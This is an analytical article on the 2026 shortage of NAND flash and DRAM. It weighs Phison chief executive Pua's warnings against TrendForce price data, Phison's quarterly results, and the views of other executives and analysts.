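| Three months after delivery | None | None |
| One month before delivery | $45,000 | $600,000 |
| Three years' supply in advance | $540,000 | $7,200,000 |

In the first row, the shops pay the company before it has to pay its supplier. In the second, the company pays for chips a month before they arrive and the shops pay two months after that, so it always has three months of flash purchases to fund. Its $500,000 in the bank would have covered this easily at the old price. At the new price it is $100,000 short, even though it makes a profit on every player.

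Paying for three years at once would take six years of profit. Interest on a $7.2 million loan at 10% would be $60,000 in the first month, out of a monthly profit of $100,000. Few banks would lend that much to a firm this small, since its main asset would be a promise of chips that don't exist yet. The company would also have to guess which chip it will need in three years, and if the agreement fixed the price and the market then fell, it would pay far more than its competitors.

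If the company refuses, it may get no flash, and its sales would then stop while it still owed wages and rent. If those come to $100,000 a month, its $500,000 would last five months. A company that used up its last chips in April would therefore run out of money in September, which is roughly the timing that Pua agreed to.

A flash maker probably wouldn't offer a three-year contract to a company this size. Small firms buy through intermediaries, which pass the terms on. Phison did so itself within weeks of the interview. Tom's Hardware's *Phison is now demanding customers pre-pay with shorter timelines*, which draws on a report in DigiTimes, quotes a letter in which Phison told customers that its main suppliers now wanted payment in advance or sooner than before, so it was asking them to pay earlier too. The letter is good evidence that terms were tightening, since it comes from Phison's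 dealings with customers rather than from a talk show, but it doesn't confirm the three-year figure.

Morales reports that Phison's board approved a plan to borrow $400 million to $500 million, an option few of its smaller customers would have had.

### Phones, televisions and repairs

Pua expected phone production to fall by 200 to 250 million units, according to heise, Rocky, Notebookcheck and the X summary. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 100 to 250 million. The lower bound of 200 million is more likely to be right, because a native speaker checked it for heise, and Rocky, from Taiwan, also gives it. According to heise, a fall of 200 to 250 million would be about 15 to 20% of world production. A fall of 100 million would be only about 8%, which an ordinary bad year might produce.

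The period is also uncertain. Notebookcheck applies the fall to 2026, while heise says there would be that many fewer phones "annually". None of the accounts explains how Pua arrived at the number. He would have heard from phone makers how much flash they were trying to buy, but those orders don't show how many phones they would build.

He also expected computer and television production to fall sharply, but gave no figures. Rocky reports that he was especially pessimistic about televisions because their buyers are more sensitive to price, and that he expected demand for consumer electronics to drop considerably over the next two to three years.

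Pua expected people to repair broken products more often over the next couple of years instead of throwing them away. PC Gamer attributed this idea to the X user and objected that building AI servers instead of phones would not help the environment. But Hollister, whose contacts had checked parts of the summary, attributed the prediction to Pua, and nothing in the accounts suggests that Pua was making an environmental argument.

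The forecasts of more repair and lower production partly overlap, because people who repair their phones replace them less often. If people replace their phones every three years, about a third of phone owners buy one each year. If they keep them seven months longer on average, yearly sales eventually fall by about 16%, which is within heise's range. So phone production could fall by 200 million without leaving 200 million people without a phone. The drop would still hurt companies that sell cheap phones, but it would be much easier on the phones' owners.

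### The 2030 estimate and the Chinese factories

Many reports credit Pua with predicting that the shortage would last until 2030. heise attributes the estimate to Phison's internal forecasts. The Chinese text of the X summary attributes it to 原廠, the memory makers, and adds that they could see no end to the shortage even in ten years. Rocky attributes the date to an internal report by one memory maker. heise had a native speaker check its translations, but the Chinese summary and the Taiwanese report are more convincing on this point. In February, Pua was therefore most likely passing on a supplier's estimate.

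The ten-year figure may well be Pua's own, since he had already told Chen, the *CommonWealth* journalist, in October 2025 that flash would be tight for a decade. SEMIVISION distinguishes a shortage until at least 2030 from Pua's broader outlook of a full decade. Pua later adopted the 2030 date. *Phison CEO Warns NAND Supply Won’t Meet Demand For Four Years* (NewMaxx, 2026) relayed a headline in August 2026 in which Pua himself predicted too little flash until 2030.

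If the estimate came from a memory maker, it deserves some suspicion. Pua heard it as a customer, and a supplier asking for three years' payment in advance benefits if customers believe that chips will be scarce for at least that long. The estimate may still be honest, as memory makers know their own building plans better than anyone else.

According to SEMIVISION, he contrasted AI with virtual reality, which faded because people didn't need it, and likened AI to personal computers, which have been around for 40 years, and smartphones, which have lasted more than 20. By his count, the AI boom was only three and a half years old. He thought data centers were taking memory that makers of phones and other devices would otherwise use for AI. Whenever supply eased a little, he expected this postponed demand to return and use up the extra memory.

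The argument about postponed demand is the better of the two, because a long-lived technology doesn't imply a long shortage. Computers have sold steadily for 40 years, and memory makers have still had repeated gluts, most recently in 2022 and 2023. How long a shortage lasts depends on whether factories catch up with demand. SEMIVISION reports a more useful remark on this point, that the memory makers' chief executives could already count on profits for the next three to five years, which gives them little reason to hurry.

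Pua did not expect Chinese factories to close the supply gap. According to Rocky, he called their expansion a drop in the bucket and said the new output would go to Chinese companies first. SEMIVISION and the X summary put the new Chinese capacity at 3 to 5% of world output initially. PC Gamer treats the X summary's passage on China as the user's own analysis, but it probably comes from the interview, since SEMIVISION and Rocky report much the same argument.

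On these figures, the new capacity is significant. If supply falls 10 to 20% short of demand, an additional 3 to 5% of output would fill between a seventh and a half of the gap, provided demand stood still. It also matters less than Pua suggested that the chips would stay in China, because a Chinese phone maker that buys more flash from YMTC needs less from Samsung or Kioxia, which leaves more for other buyers. Pua's argument about timing is stronger. New factories take at least two years, so the added capacity could not have helped a company that was running out of chips in the second half of 2026. The machines for those factories were also scarce, and demand from AI was growing faster than Chinese production.

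### The Vera Rubin calculation

Pua said that each unit of Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia AI systems due in the second half of 2026, needs more than 20 terabytes of SSD storage. He said that 10 million units would use about 20% of the previous year's output of NAND flash, not counting storage for any data they produced.

To write each new fragment of a reply, a language model uses numbers it has calculated for all the earlier text. Engineers call the saved numbers the KV cache, and saving them means the model doesn't have to repeat the calculations every time. But the cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the HBM beside the processor is small and expensive. NVIDIA therefore announced a separate storage platform for Rubin that holds the cache on flash and lets many machines share it. This is a new use for flash, in addition to the drives that AI servers already contain.

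Ten million units at 20 terabytes each need 200 million terabytes, or 200 exabytes. That is 20% of world output only if the world makes about 1,000 exabytes of NAND flash a year, and published estimates suggest that it does. Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, equates 44.8 exabytes with 4 to 5% of the supply in 2025, which implies a total of about 900 to 1,120 exabytes. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Next Generation of AI Systems Could Alone Gobble Up Millions* reports that Citi analysts equate 115.2 exabytes with 9.3% of projected demand, which implies total demand of about 1,240 exabytes.

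PC Gamer and others translated the X summary as "tens of millions" of units, but SEMIVISION, Rocky and Notebookcheck all give 10 million. The larger figure can't be right, because even 20 million units would need 400 exabytes, or 40% of the year's output. The error probably comes from the Chinese word 千萬, which means ten million but which translators often render as "tens of millions". Notebookcheck makes a smaller change, giving the 20% as a share of 2026 capacity instead of the previous year's output.

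The accounts also disagree about what the 20 terabytes refers to. Rocky assigns it to a system, Notebookcheck to a board and SEMIVISION to a single GPU. Only the per-GPU figure fits the other estimates. Citi expected about 16 terabytes of flash cache for each GPU, or 1,152 terabytes for a rack of 72. Dolphin Research adds about 850 terabytes of ordinary SSDs per rack, which brings the total to about 28 terabytes per GPU. Pua's "more than 20" falls between 16 and 28, so it is reasonable, though somewhat high if he meant only the cache.

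The figure of 10 million GPUs is the weak point. Dolphin Research reported that the market expected about 39,000 racks in 2026, or 2.8 million GPUs. Citi thought shipments could reach 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million GPUs, in 2027. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server rack* reported in January that Nvidia's partners would start selling Rubin systems only in the second half of 2026, which left very little time to ship 10 million GPUs that year.

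| Estimate | GPUs (million) | Flash per GPU (terabytes) | Total (exabytes) | Share of world NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pua, in SEMIVISION's account | 10 | 20 | 200 | About 20% of 2025 output |
| Dolphin Research, for 2026 | 2.8 | 16 | 44.8 | 4–5% of 2025 supply |
| Citi, for 2027 | 7.2 | 16 | 115.2 | 9.3% of projected demand |

Pua seems to have meant the 10 million figure as a supposition. SEMIVISION, Rocky and PC Gamer all include an "if" before it, while Notebookcheck reported 10 million "scheduled" units and OC3D described them as expected shipments. The calculation is sound as an example of how much flash a new kind of server might need, but it is too high by a factor of about four as a forecast for 2026.

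Even so, 4 or 5% of world supply is a lot of extra demand for a market that was already short. SEMIVISION reports that the industry expected to make somewhere between 7 and 19% more flash in 2026 than in 2025 ("high single digits to teens"). If the increase was 10%, the cache in Nvidia's new servers would take nearly half of it. By August, production of the new systems was already making flash harder to get, according to the headline that NewMaxx (2026) passed on in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Production Ramp-Up Is Now Squeezing TLC NAND Supply*.

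## March to June 2026, rising prices and Phison's own interest

The contract price of ordinary DRAM almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026, when Pua gave his television interview. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) puts the rise over the previous quarter at about 93 to 98%. NAND flash rose by about 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* (2026).

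### How the increases added up

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), dated 31 March, forecast further second-quarter rises of 58 to 63% for ordinary DRAM and 70 to 75% for NAND flash. TrendForce repeated the DRAM figure on 1 June. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026), which reprints a TrendForce note from May, reports that flash contracts settled higher than expected. The module maker ADATA said only that both kinds of memory were going up by more than 40%. Borecraft's *Adata says DRAM and NAND are up 40% in Q2* (2026) suggests that ADATA either wanted to look cautious to investors or was getting better prices than most.

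Quarterly rises compound because each applies to the previous quarter's price. A DRAM chip that cost $10 on contract in the last quarter of 2025 cost $19.30 to $19.80 in the first quarter of 2026. A second rise of 58 to 63% takes the price to between $30.50 and $32.30, whereas adding the two percentages would give about $26. The table sets the price in the last quarter of 2025 at 100.

| Contract price | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 (forecast) |
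|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 100 | 193–198 | 305–323 |
| NAND flash | 100 | 160 | 272–280 |

Even with ADATA's minimum rise of 40%, DRAM would have reached about 2.7 times its earlier price and flash about 2.2 times. Because increases compound, a smaller percentage rise later can still add a lot to the price. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of only 13 to 18% for DRAM in the third quarter, but that would add $4 to $6 to a chip that had cost $10 nine months before.

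HBM contract prices, meanwhile, were falling, which TrendForce found had held back SK Hynix's average price. It also found that cloud companies were turning from specialized AI servers to general-purpose ones, which use ordinary DRAM. In 2023 and 2024 data centers had mainly taken factory capacity away from ordinary DRAM, but by early 2026 they were also bidding for it.

### Small buyers

Small buyers fared worse than these averages. According to TrendForce, memory makers had reduced shipments to PC makers and module makers even though demand for PCs was weakening. A PC maker that received only part of its allocation had to buy the rest at a higher price. Cloud companies readily accepted the increases, and other customers then had to accept them or risk losing their supply.

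Reports in March also described sellers quoting memory prices by the hour. A large company on a quarterly contract would hardly notice. A small one normally asks for a quotation, works out what its product will cost, perhaps consults its bank, and then orders. If the quotation lapses after an hour, the company has to commit its money before it knows whether the product will make a profit. TrendForce's contract figures don't include terms like these, so they probably understate how hard the spring was for small firms.

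TrendForce found a wider supply gap for eMMC and for UFS, a faster kind of built-in storage, than for any other flash product. Both compete with data-center SSDs for the same production capacity but earn the memory maker much less. Pua had said in February that eMMC was hard to find even at $20, and TrendForce's finding supports his claim about scarcity but not the price. LPDDR4X, the type of DRAM common in cheaper phones, was heading for a price rise of at least 70 to 75% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026).

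For some low-cost goods, the memory already cost more than the finished product's selling price. No manufacturer can keep selling such a product for long, even with all the memory it needs. The smaller Taiwanese DRAM makers made up some of the shortfall with older types of memory, and Winbond's revenue rose by 91% in the first quarter, to nearly $568 million. But Winbond, Nanya and PSMC together earned only about 2% of the industry's $97 billion in revenue, and their output was far too small to replace the supply the big three were withdrawing.

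### TurboQuant and the brief fall in March

On 24 March Google publicized TurboQuant, a method of compressing the KV cache, where a language model stores earlier calculations. TurboQuant randomly rotates the data, which spreads the values so evenly that very coarse rounding does little harm, and then uses one more bit per number to correct the error. This reduces each number from the usual 16 bits to about three, so the cache shrinks to about a fifth of its size.

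Memory shares fell briefly, even though Google's researchers had described TurboQuant in a paper almost a year earlier. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* (2026) reports that DDR5 kit prices also fell in the United States and China during March. TurboQuant can explain only the drop in the last week of that month. Shoppers' reluctance to pay the new prices more likely caused the earlier drop, as TrendForce was already describing a shrinking retail market.

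A method that lets each conversation use less memory does not necessarily reduce total memory use. Suppose a server has 100 gigabytes of memory. The model takes 40, and the caches of 60 users take one gigabyte each. If each cache shrinks to a fifth of its size, the operator can serve the same 60 users with 52 gigabytes, or 300 users with the original 100. If only 60 people want the service, the operator will buy less memory next time. If others are waiting, or users want longer conversations, they will soon fill the freed memory. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

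The paradox does not always occur. In this example, use would have to grow fivefold before the operator needed as much memory as before, which is more growth than one improvement would probably cause. But many operators already stored the cache in eight bits, so they would save less, and TurboQuant does not reduce the memory needed to hold the model. TurboQuant is more of a problem for Pua's Vera Rubin calculation, because much of the flash in Nvidia's new systems was meant to hold the cache.

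Memory buyers did not behave as if demand was about to fall. A week after Google's announcement, TrendForce was forecasting the second-quarter rises described above. Phison's March revenue was a record NT$18.32 billion, 50% more than in February. *Phison Electronics sees AI-driven demand surge, downplays retail memory price swings* (Han, 2026) reported that the company played down changes in retail prices. By 11 May the main index of American chip shares had risen 60% in six weeks.

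### The argument over how long it would last

In March, SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expected the shortage to last until 2030, with wafer supply about 20% below demand. He thought new wafer capacity takes four or five years to build, which fits that date. Borecraft's *Transcend chair says memory shortage runs into 2028* (2026) reports that Peter Shu, chairman of the module maker Transcend, expected DRAM and flash to stay short through 2027 and possibly into 2028.

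The best-known sceptic was Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket*, quotes him describing the boom as "Same cycle, except bigger amplitude." Shih said that for 60 years memory makers have rushed to build factories when prices were high, the factories have all opened at about the same time, and prices have crashed. He recalled talking about three years earlier to a memory executive who was losing money and waiting for a better time to start a new factory, though Shih thought the right time was then.

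Chey and Shih disagree less than their tone suggests. The new factories were due to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, so neither man's argument implies much extra supply before then. After that, small differences in growth rates greatly affect when supply catches up with demand. With supply growing by 20% a year, Chey's gap of 20% would take just over five years to close if demand grew by 15% a year, and about two and a half years if demand grew by 10%.

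A forecast of 2030 therefore depends on several more years of rapid growth in data-center spending. Servers already made up 60 to 70% of memory demand, compared with about 30% before the AI boom, according to analysts at the bank Jefferies whom Roytburg cites. Most data-center spending comes from a few companies, and the shortage could end early if two or three of them changed their plans. Long-term agreements make this less likely because they commit customers to buying, but memory makers were also using them to support new factories, which would bring forward the surplus that Shih expected. Shih argues convincingly about how the boom will end but doesn't say when, and a small manufacturer could easily go bankrupt before the crash.

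### Phison's results in 2026

The shortage made Phison extremely profitable. The table's figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Phison's *1Q26 Consolidated Financial Report Announcement and April Revenue Announcement* (2026) and *2Q26 Consolidated Financial Report Announcement* (2026). The first announcement also gives the figures for the end of 2025, as comparisons. Third-quarter revenue and earnings per share come from *今年EPS上看464元！「這大廠」AI儲存商機旺 法人喊買目標價1800元* (2026), by the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網. Third-quarter net profit is the nine-month total in IT之家's *群联 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 719.38 亿新台币* (2026) minus the net profit for the first two quarters.

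| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Net profit (NT$ billion) | Profit as share of revenue | Earnings per share (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 22.8 | 4.6 | 20.3% | 21.74 |
| Q1 2026 | 41.0 | 15.2 | 37.0% | 68.80 |
| Q2 2026 | 67.9 | 26.2 | 38.6% | 118.57 |
| Q3 2026 | 86.1 | 30.5 | 35.5% | 138.09 |

Phison made a profit of NT$71.9 billion (about US$2.2 billion) over the nine months. Its revenue for all of 2025 was only slightly higher, at NT$72.7 billion, according to Phison's *Material Information* (2026).

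Much of this profit probably came from flash that Phison had bought before prices rose. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, rose from about 29% in the second quarter of 2025 to 65.3% a year later. By then its inventory was equivalent to 297 days of sales, or almost ten months. If a company buys flash for $100 and sells the finished drives for $140, its gross margin is 29%. If the price of flash doubles while the chips are in the warehouse, and the company still charges 40% more than the current price of flash, it sells the drives for $280 and its gross margin rises to 64%.

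A doubling would therefore explain nearly the whole increase, and contract prices had more than doubled. In May Pua denied that Phison's strength had ever depended on "low-cost inventory strategies" and credited its technology and custom designs. Those may well have helped, as did a shift towards more profitable products, but it is hard to believe that they mattered more than having ten months of stock while prices were rising so fast.

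After the second-quarter results, Phison's shares briefly fell below NT$2,000. A commentator quoted in 三立新聞網's *「這檔」記憶體EPS衝118.57元！股價跌曝一隱憂* (2026) attributed the fall to investors' fears that the benefit of cheap inventory would run out. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 27% but net profit by only about 16%. Slower profit growth would be expected as more expensive chips replaced older ones, but investment gains may also have contributed to the gap, since they had added about NT$14 to the previous quarter's earnings per share.

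### Stock, borrowing and data-center drives

Phison's inventory grew from NT$35.6 billion at the end of 2025 to NT$50 billion at the end of February, according to PC Gamer's *Phison CEO says 'both money and inventory are insufficient'* (2026). It reached NT$72.2 billion at the end of March and NT$91.8 billion at the end of June. These figures measure what Phison paid for its inventory, so they don't necessarily mean it was hoarding chips. The value of its inventory rose by 27% between March and June, while TrendForce expected flash contract prices to rise by at least 70%, so Phison may have had fewer chips in June than in March.

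Even a profitable company needs cash to replace each chip with a more expensive one. The planned loan of $400 million to $500 million was worth roughly NT$13 billion to NT$16 billion, about as much as Phison's inventory had grown in January and February. The company also had long-term agreements with six NAND flash suppliers and two DRAM suppliers, some requiring prepayment, according to Borecraft's *Phison revenue growth and NAND flash projections for 2026* (2026). Phison (2026) told investors on its August earnings call that cash had been tight at the end of March. Its position improved after customers paid and it issued a convertible bond, which lenders can exchange for shares.

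Phison was also moving its business to data centers. PC Gamer put data-center SSDs at 30% of its revenue in the first quarter. In the second quarter, a broader category that Phison calls AI ecosystem solutions made up 38% of revenue, while retail sales fell below 5%. The AI category reached 57% by the third quarter, according to 三立新聞網's *搶占AI生態系大餅！「這記憶體大廠」業務暴增88% 今年EPS上看36.48元* (2026). The category includes boot drives, the small SSDs that servers start up from. Han (2026) reported in *Phison 1H26 revenue tops NT$100B as AI orders extend to 1H27* that shipments of these drives rose 5,600% from a year earlier, clearly from a very low base.

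Like the memory makers, but on a smaller scale, Phison was sending scarce flash to data centers because they paid more. This also let Pua talk about the collapse of consumer electronics without alarming people about Phison's main market. Phison still supplied consumer electronics, however, and its June shipments of phone controllers were 47% higher than a year earlier, although phone sales were expected to decline.

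### Did Pua gain from warning of a shortage?

He had something to gain from the warning. Worried customers order sooner and bargain less, and Phison had billions of dollars' worth of flash products to sell. It was also promoting aiDAPTIV+, which uses flash to make up for limited DRAM in AI computers, so even a DRAM shortage gave it a sales argument.

Pua was also a buyer, and buyers usually do better by playing down scarcity. Public alarm encourages rival buyers to order more of the flash Phison needs, and shows suppliers that Phison will pay higher prices. In August he told investors that supply was a serious problem at any price. Phison's spending suggests that he meant it, since a chief executive who only wanted to scare customers would have little reason to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars to buy chips at record prices. Phison also limited its dividend to about 32% of first-half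 earnings, partly because of continuing supply constraints, though the payout was still the largest in its history. This doesn't prove that he was right, because many of the companies that bought too much during the pandemic were sincere too.

Not every company that buys and resells memory benefits from a shortage. Transcend's profit fell by 40% in the third quarter as its shipments dropped and its buying costs rose (Han, 2026, *Transcend Information’s 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record*). Phison could end up in the same position once its cheaper stock ran out. Until then, Pua's interest as a seller was much stronger than his interest as a buyer, as the 2026 results strongly indicate.

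Several of the companies that agreed with Pua also profit from high prices, so their agreement adds little evidence. In June Silicon Motion, Phison's main rival in controllers, also expected supply to get worse in 2027 (Shilov, *Silicon Motion increases sales of SSD controllers amid NAND shortage*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was 131% higher than a year earlier (Han, *Silicon Motion posts fourth straight revenue record, eyes 100% 2026 growth*, 2026). ADATA's chairman predicted a worse DRAM shortage in 2027 while announcing a record nine-month profit of NT$33.65 billion (三立新聞網, *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關*, 2026). Borecraft considers whether Transcend's chairman was talking up his own business and decides that he had support, but part of that support comes from Pua.

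Device makers have the opposite interest, since they pay for the memory. HP put RAM and storage at 35% of the cost of a PC. Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 by up to $150 in March. These examples should be treated with some caution, because manufacturers can use a shortage as an excuse to raise prices. Apple's example is harder to dismiss. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, warned analysts that memory costs would keep reducing the company's gross margin, and chief executives don't like to give investors that kind of news.

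TrendForce sells research to both buyers and sellers and doesn't profit directly when flash prices rise. Its surveys confirm that prices were rising very fast, that memory makers were favoring data centers and that parts for cheap devices were scarce. Shih, who expected a crash, also said he had never seen price increases like those of the previous six months. These sources support Pua's description of the market in spring 2026, so readers don't have to rely on his word for it.

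His forecasts for 2027 warrant more caution. In early June he warned that shortages could be more severe in 2027 than in the second half of 2026, according to Han. Later that month, *Phison says NAND shortage has no end in sight* (Han, 2026) quoted him as saying there was "no end in sight" to the flash shortage, and its headline reported orders booked into the second quarter of 2027. TrendForce expected no meaningful expansion of flash capacity before late 2027 or 2028, which supports him on supply. But a worse shortage also requires demand to keep outgrowing supply, and Phison's order book is weak evidence of that because worried customers readily over-order. In early July TrendForce was already reporting that PC and phone makers were close to the limit of what they could afford.

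## July to December 2026, memory supply and prices

Pua had expected the second half of 2026 to be worse than the first. He was mostly right about DRAM, but the shortage had eased in part of the NAND flash market by November. Memory cost more in the autumn than in June, and at least one module maker could not get enough chips through its contracts. Prices were rising much more slowly than in the spring, though, and makers of cheap devices had cut their flash orders to a minimum.

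The table compares June with December on four measures. The December price figures extend the earlier calculation using TrendForce's forecasts, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's findings on eMMC, and Herbst describes Team Group's experience.

| Measure | June 2026 | December 2026 |
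|---|---|---|
| Contract price of ordinary DRAM (last quarter of 2025 = 100) | 305–323 | 379–438 |
| Speed of price rises, per quarter | DRAM 58–63%, NAND flash 70–75% | DRAM 10–15%, NAND flash 15–20% (forecast in October) |
| Share of orders filled | Memory makers had cut shipments to PC and module makers | Team Group's contracts did not bring in enough chips |
| Availability to small buyers | eMMC and UFS had the widest supply gaps in flash | Makers of cheap devices ordered little eMMC because they couldn't pay more |

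The first two rows rest on much stronger evidence than the others. TrendForce surveys prices regularly, but there is no comparable public index of how many orders suppliers fill, so information on availability comes only from remarks by companies and their suppliers.

### Contract prices in the third and fourth quarters

The memory market had a short lull in June, when TrendForce found that spot buyers were resisting higher quotations (EMSNow, *Memory Spot Price Update*, 2026). Prices rose again from the middle of the month as supply tightened and customers bought stock early (Han, *Memory prices rebound as supply tightens, with global buyers facing higher costs*, 2026). By the end of June, the shortage had spread from HBM and the best DRAM to almost every kind of memory (Han, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*, 2026).

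TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 13 to 18% in the third quarter. According to Evertiq, prices rose mainly because North American cloud companies signed long-term agreements and then ordered additional server modules. The agreements were supposed to cover these companies' needs for years, so the extra orders are good evidence that data-center demand was still growing faster than the companies had planned. Older chips also became more expensive. Nanya and Winbond, which concentrate on older chips, increased their revenue by 60% and 49% in one quarter.

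For the fourth quarter TrendForce forecast a rise of 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM, or 15 to 20% with HBM included, and it had not changed those figures by 1 December. It also forecast 15 to 20% for NAND flash. (Evertiq prints the third-quarter figure for flash as "18~13%", an obvious misprint, so the table above has no price level for flash.)

Prices rose by very different amounts for different chips. According to Team Group, the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports only that DRAM prices had more than doubled since the end of 2025. Part of the gap comes from the different starting dates, because prices rose steeply in the last months of 2025. A single figure for the rise in memory prices is therefore unclear without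 the chip and the months it covers.

### Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter

Higher prices accounted for almost all of the growth in DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. According to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, were up only about 4%. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 divided by 1.04).

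TechRadar doesn't make clear whether shipments rose 4% over a year or over one quarter. Even if they had grown by 20% over the year, the average price would still have been 3.9 times as high as a year earlier.

The average price was $1.90 per gigabit. Server memory cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the previous boom, in 2018. PC makers were paying well above the 2026 average. At $48, the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $3 per gigabit. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October, or $3.44 per gigabit, although DDR4 is older and slower. Price ceilings in large customers' long-term agreements probably lower the average.

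Counterpoint also found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled. It attributes the decline in share to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and rely heavily on general-purpose servers with ordinary DDR5.

This reverses the situation in 2023, when HBM was more profitable. By Micron's ratio, a wafer yields about three times as many bits of DDR5 as of HBM. Counterpoint expected the newest HBM to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, for every $4 a wafer would earn as HBM, it could earn about $9 as DDR5 sold at $3 per gigabit. Memory makers now have good reason to make more ordinary DRAM, but much of it goes into servers, so PC and phone makers gain little.

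### Why buyers disagreed about the shortage

In September, Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, thought the shortage of PC components was easing. Lee (2026) reports in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* that Chen found memory supply tight only for high-end DDR5. Chen added that suppliers were still raising prices, sometimes without much justification.

In late October, DigiTimes' industry sources instead predicted that leading manufacturers' supply of DRAM would shrink by 30 to 50% for the next two or three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). On 2 November, Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, told investors that the worst period would run from then until the end of June 2027.

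The predicted fall of 30 to 50% probably refers to what these companies would sell to certain customers, such as module makers. It can't refer to all the DRAM they make, because TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. If memory makers sold a tenth of their output to module makers and cut those sales by 40%, they would cause a crisis for the module makers by moving only 4% of their output to other customers.

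Acer buys for a shrinking PC market. The research firm Gartner measured a 22.5% fall in PC shipments over a year. A manufacturer whose sales fall that much can lose a fifth of its memory supply and still have enough for every computer it sells. PC brands were also fitting smaller SSDs in mainstream models and selling off machines they had already built, so they needed few additional drives. 蘇 reports that memory makers became more flexible about the price of those drives.

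PC brands nevertheless kept buying DRAM aggressively. TrendForce attributed this to fear that memory makers might move more PC capacity to servers in 2027. The purchases are consistent with what Acer's chairman said, since a company can have enough memory for this quarter and still worry about the next. They also tighten supply for other buyers.

Team Group has no such cushion because it sells little besides memory. Gerry Chen said its contracts did not supply enough chips, so it had to buy on the spot market at 30 to 50% above the contract price. According to TrendForce, memory makers were delivering the agreed volumes to PC and module makers each quarter in 2026, so Team Group's contracts were probably for fewer chips than it needed.

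Like Pua, Gerry Chen had an interest in sounding alarmed. Team Group had just reported record quarterly revenue of NT$10.14 billion and a net profit of NT$3.62 billion. Even so, he seems unlikely to have invented the premium he described, because it raises Team Group's own costs. TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026) adds that businesses now provided about 64% of Team Group's revenue, up from 24% a year before. Shoppers and small shops were therefore also competing with companies for the memory Team Group managed to buy.

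Cheap devices depend on eMMC, so TrendForce's findings on it are the most relevant to Pua's warning. In the spring, eMMC and UFS had the widest supply gaps in flash memory. By October, phone brands were mostly using up their stocks, and makers of televisions, set-top boxes and wearables earned too little per device to accept higher prices. Customers ordered only enough to maintain their relationships with suppliers.

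The market looks less tight when manufacturers drop products, but it may be no better for a small manufacturer. A company that gives up on a television model stops ordering eMMC, which reduces the measured shortage by the amount it would have bought. Pua's prediction was about companies that could not get memory, but by autumn the price was at least as large an obstacle for makers of cheap devices.

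### Spot prices and the fall in flash

Han reported on 5 November that suppliers still saw demand for NAND flash but thought its price could not rise further (*NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, 2026). Spot prices had already started to fall. Bank of America put the drop at about 20% since mid to late October, according to Eastmoney's *美银：10月中下旬以来NAND闪存现货价格大跌20%* (2026). TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) gives the same percentage for a shorter period, but Bank of America's longer period is safer to cite.

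A 512-gigabit flash chip, priced on the wafer before packaging, cost $14.30, down 32% from a quarter earlier. A one-terabit chip cost $24.90, down 19%, according to HardverFokusz's *Zuhan a NAND flash memóriák ára a piacon* (2026). That was still 2.3 times the $10.70 Pua had quoted for a one-terabit chip a year before.

Contract prices fell next. The usual benchmark is a 128-gigabit MLC chip for memory cards and USB drives. It cost $30.61 in September and October, then fell 8% to $28.20 in November, its first drop in 23 months, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). Ehsan (2026) reports in *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?* that the price had risen 14-fold before the drop.

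Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) attributes this fall in price to customers who switched to other kinds of flash because the old benchmark chip had become so expensive and hard to find. At $28.20, that chip costs about 22 cents per gigabit, compared with 3 cents for the 512-gigabit chip, though the second price excludes packaging and testing. Manufacturers that can't afford to redesign their products still pay the higher price.

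The fall in one contract price is consistent with TrendForce's forecast that flash prices as a whole would rise by 15 to 20% in the quarter. TrendForce expected price increases to accelerate only for data-center SSDs, with demand up by more than 80% in 2026 and most of the new supply already reserved. If data centers accounted for half of flash sales by value and their prices rose by 35%, while prices for the other half stayed the same, the average increase would be 17.5%.

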